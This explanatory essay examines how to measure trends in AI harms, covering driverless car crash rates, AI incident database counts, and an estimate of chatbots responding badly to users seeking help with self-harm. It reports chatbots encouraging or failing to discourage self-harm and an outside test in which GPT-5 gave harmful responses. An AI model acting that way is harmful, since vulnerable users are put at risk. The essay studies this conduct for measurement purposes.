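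The mileage is the weaker part of this calculation. To estimate it for 2025, the researchers scaled up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry. These were its share of miles driven, 49%, and its share of crash reports, 68%. The second is a good guide to mileage only if Waymo crashes about as often per mile as its competitors. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the first estimate and about 7.5 using only the second. Both are below 9.4, so the rate probably fell, but it is hard to know by how much.

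### The rise in the AI Incident Database

Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% "year-over-year" from 2022 to 2024. This is almost certainly a yearly rate rather than the total rise over the period, because the security blog RockCyber, quoting an earlier report, gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% on 2023. Two yearly rises of 50% make a total rise of 125%, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. The count rose again to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

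Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Nobody has measured the size of that effect. If scrutiny made each harm 1.5 times as likely to enter the database, harms rose by 50% over the two years rather than 125%. Journalists may also tire of stories that have become routine. If each harm instead became half as likely to be recorded, harms rose by 350%.

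Attention can also move from one kind of harm to another. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Discrimination reports may have fallen because algorithms became less biased or because reporters moved on to deepfakes. The harm categories come from a language-model tool that its developers have not fully validated. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the yearly figures also change as editors add older cases, so the latest year is often the least complete.

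Turning the database's total into a rate makes little sense because the total includes car crashes, wrongful arrests and scams, and no single measure of exposure suits them all.

Trout and colleagues made a narrower estimate, for the most advanced general-purpose models. They combined incident reports, lawsuits and companies' records of banned accounts and harmful content into an incident index, and users, messages, text processed and business spending into a usage index. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose nearly fourfold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them.

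The ratio depends on both harm per use and the chance that a harm is recorded, so its fall does not by itself show that AI became safer to use. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting of routine incidents has grown, and that this heavily outweighs the effect of extra media attention. If so, part of the apparent improvement is not real. If an incident in 2025 was only a fifth as likely to be recorded as one in 2023, harm per use did not fall at all. Leaving out one or two sources would not reveal a bias that most of them shared.

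One of their comparisons does not depend on press coverage. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's actions against harmful content and its reports of such content grew 5.1-fold, while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Harmful content per message may have fallen further, since better detection would increase the number of violations found.

### Asking a narrower question

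Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question instead of a database total. In it, they specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | In the self-harm question |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
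| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year |

A researcher could instead ask about teenagers, or about completed suicides, and might get a different trend.

Researchers next estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Ideally, they take each number directly from an authoritative source, such as the crash filings. Otherwise, they combine partial sources or, if there are too few, ask experts for a plausible range. They make no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

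They then classify the trend by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. "Escalating" means both are rising, and "receding" means neither is. "Concentrating" means fewer people are exposed but each faces a higher risk. "Mitigating" means harm per exposure is falling while exposure grows, which can sound too reassuring because the number of people harmed may still be rising.

The option to abstain is one of the method's best features. Mengesha and colleagues abstained when they asked whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. Reports by the telecoms company Verizon showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. An analyst could have used these figures to report either a rise or a fall. But the organisations that supply Verizon's data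 change from year to year, and the size of the firm was unknown in most of the sector's breaches. There was also no usable measure of exposure, because nobody knows how many attacks failed.

### The chatbot and self-harm estimate

For the self-harm question, no source gave the number of relevant conversations, so the researchers estimated it from partial figures. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and scaled that number up to include other chatbots, based on ChatGPT's share of web traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that rate to their user count. Finally, they multiplied by the share of such conversations in which they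 assumed the chatbot responded badly.

The table follows these steps for the first and last months. The monthly totals are calculated from the researchers' inputs.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
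| Relevant conversations in the month | 226,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 136,000 | 129,000 |

Adding up all the months gives the yearly figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
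| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad responses rose because use grew faster than safety improved.

If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, undesired responses reached roughly 650,000 in July and then fell by about four-fifths, to about 129,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. Someone who saw only the yearly totals would miss this decline and think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

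### Why the falling rate depends on OpenAI's figures

The estimated number of users has almost no effect on the rate. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by an assumed share, so dividing bad responses by relevant conversations just gives back the average share. If there were ten times as many relevant conversations, there would also be ten times as many bad responses, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%.

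The fall therefore comes from three assumed shares: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Mengesha and colleagues based these on OpenAI's published comparisons of an older ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, with the August release of GPT-5 and its October update. They applied the same shares to every company's chatbots.

For its tests, OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million may be much too high. The tests are better evidence of improvement than of the totals, provided that responses to ordinary conversations improved about as much as responses to difficult ones.

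The size of the improvement also depends on the test. On one set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of undesired answers fell from 23% for the August version to 9% for the October version. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the failure rate on a test about self-harm intent fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a smaller improvement. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers, a smaller cut than the 87% implied by a fall from 60% to 8%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

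An outside test casts doubt on the August improvement in particular, because it found no sign of a two-thirds fall in bad responses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. According to Futurism, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 responses and GPT-4o in 52. The difference could be due to chance, and some prompts were explicit requests for harmful material rather than for support. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect its October update.

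The next table shows how the 2025 result changes with different assumptions, if the total is still 12 million conversations and the number of users grows steadily.

| Assumption about undesired responses | Share in 2025 | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every chatbot improved as Mengesha and colleagues assume | 33% | 4 million |
| ChatGPT improved that much, but other chatbots stayed at 60% | About 43% | 5.2 million |
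| No chatbot improved until October, then all improved by 52% | About 49% | 5.9 million |
| No chatbot improved | 60% | 7.2 million |

The rate falls in every row except the last, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size. The evidence is much better for ChatGPT than for its competitors. As of May 2026, Google had not said what proportion of Gemini users had such conversations. Character platforms, where users talk to an invented persona, have fewer users but are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the widely reported suicides. The rate among teenagers could be rising even if the average is falling.

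Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to show how uncertain their classification was. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. But the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. The weights therefore include uncertainty about user numbers, which barely affects the rate, and don't directly test the assumed shares that determine the rate.

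### When reporting bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 5% of harms in each of two years, both counts are far too low, but a 50% rise in the count still means a 50% rise in harms. This works only if the chance of a harm being recorded stays the same, which they say requires a fixed method of measurement.

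When coverage is low, a small change in the chance that a harm is recorded can greatly change the count. If that chance rises from 5% to 7.5%, the count rises by 50% even though nothing else has changed. A rise from 90% to 92.5% would increase the count by less than 3%. Trends are therefore least reliable for the harms that databases mostly miss.

The official count of police killings had this problem. After officials began searching the web for deaths, the number recorded by the Arrest-Related Deaths program rose by 39% between 2009 and 2011, from 496 to 689. But Banks and colleagues estimated that the program's coverage also rose, from 55% to 69%. Dividing each count by its coverage gives about 900 killings in 2009 and 1,000 in 2011, a rise of about 11%. Better coverage explains the rest. (The coverage figures assume that the program's records and the FBI's were independent, so the 11%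 is approximate.)

The chance that an AI incident gets recorded is also changing, as reporting laws take effect and companies look harder for incidents after the Hugging Face breach. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 included a section on AI for the first time, and counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. A chart that treated the missing 2024 figure as zero would show these complaints rising from none to about 4,400 in a year.

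When the people running a count change their method, they can use the old and new methods together for a while to show how much of any change in the count comes from the method. A database could also track the trend with a separate count based on a fixed set of newspapers and search terms, while its editors search more widely for the main list.

Researchers who have no such overlap can work out how large a change in reporting would overturn their result. For the driverless car rate to have stayed the same, the share of crashes that companies reported would have had to fall by 42% in a single year. That seems unlikely when reporting is compulsory. A 42% fall in news coverage of a chatbot's mistakes is much more plausible, since the novelty could wear off.

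### When surveys and company data should replace incident lists

An incident list is a reasonable basis for a rate when the harm is easy to notice and someone has a duty to report it. It works less well for very common or private harms.

Sexual deepfakes are too common to list one by one. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. An incident database might cover all of them in one entry, so its count would stay the same if the number of images halved. A yearly survey with the same question each time could detect the change, at least among victims who knew about the images.

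Surveys can also show how the chance of being recorded is changing. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. Mengesha and colleagues use this figure to scale up FBI complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that often uses AI-generated media, and estimate about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But applying the same percentage to both years assumes that victims did not become more willing to complain. A yearly survey could check this by asking victims whether they reported the fraud.

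For private conversations with chatbots, company data are hard to replace. Surveys can show roughly how exposure is growing. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. But surveys are a poor way to measure how often chatbots respond badly, because users may not recognise a bad response.

The most useful figures companies could publish are the number of ordinary conversations about self-harm each month and the share of undesired responses in a random sample of them. Separate figures for teenagers would show whether they were benefiting from any improvement. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. It could reduce this problem by regrading some old conversations under the new definitions. Outsiders would still need to check the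 sample, since a company could lower its rate by narrowing its definition of a bad response.
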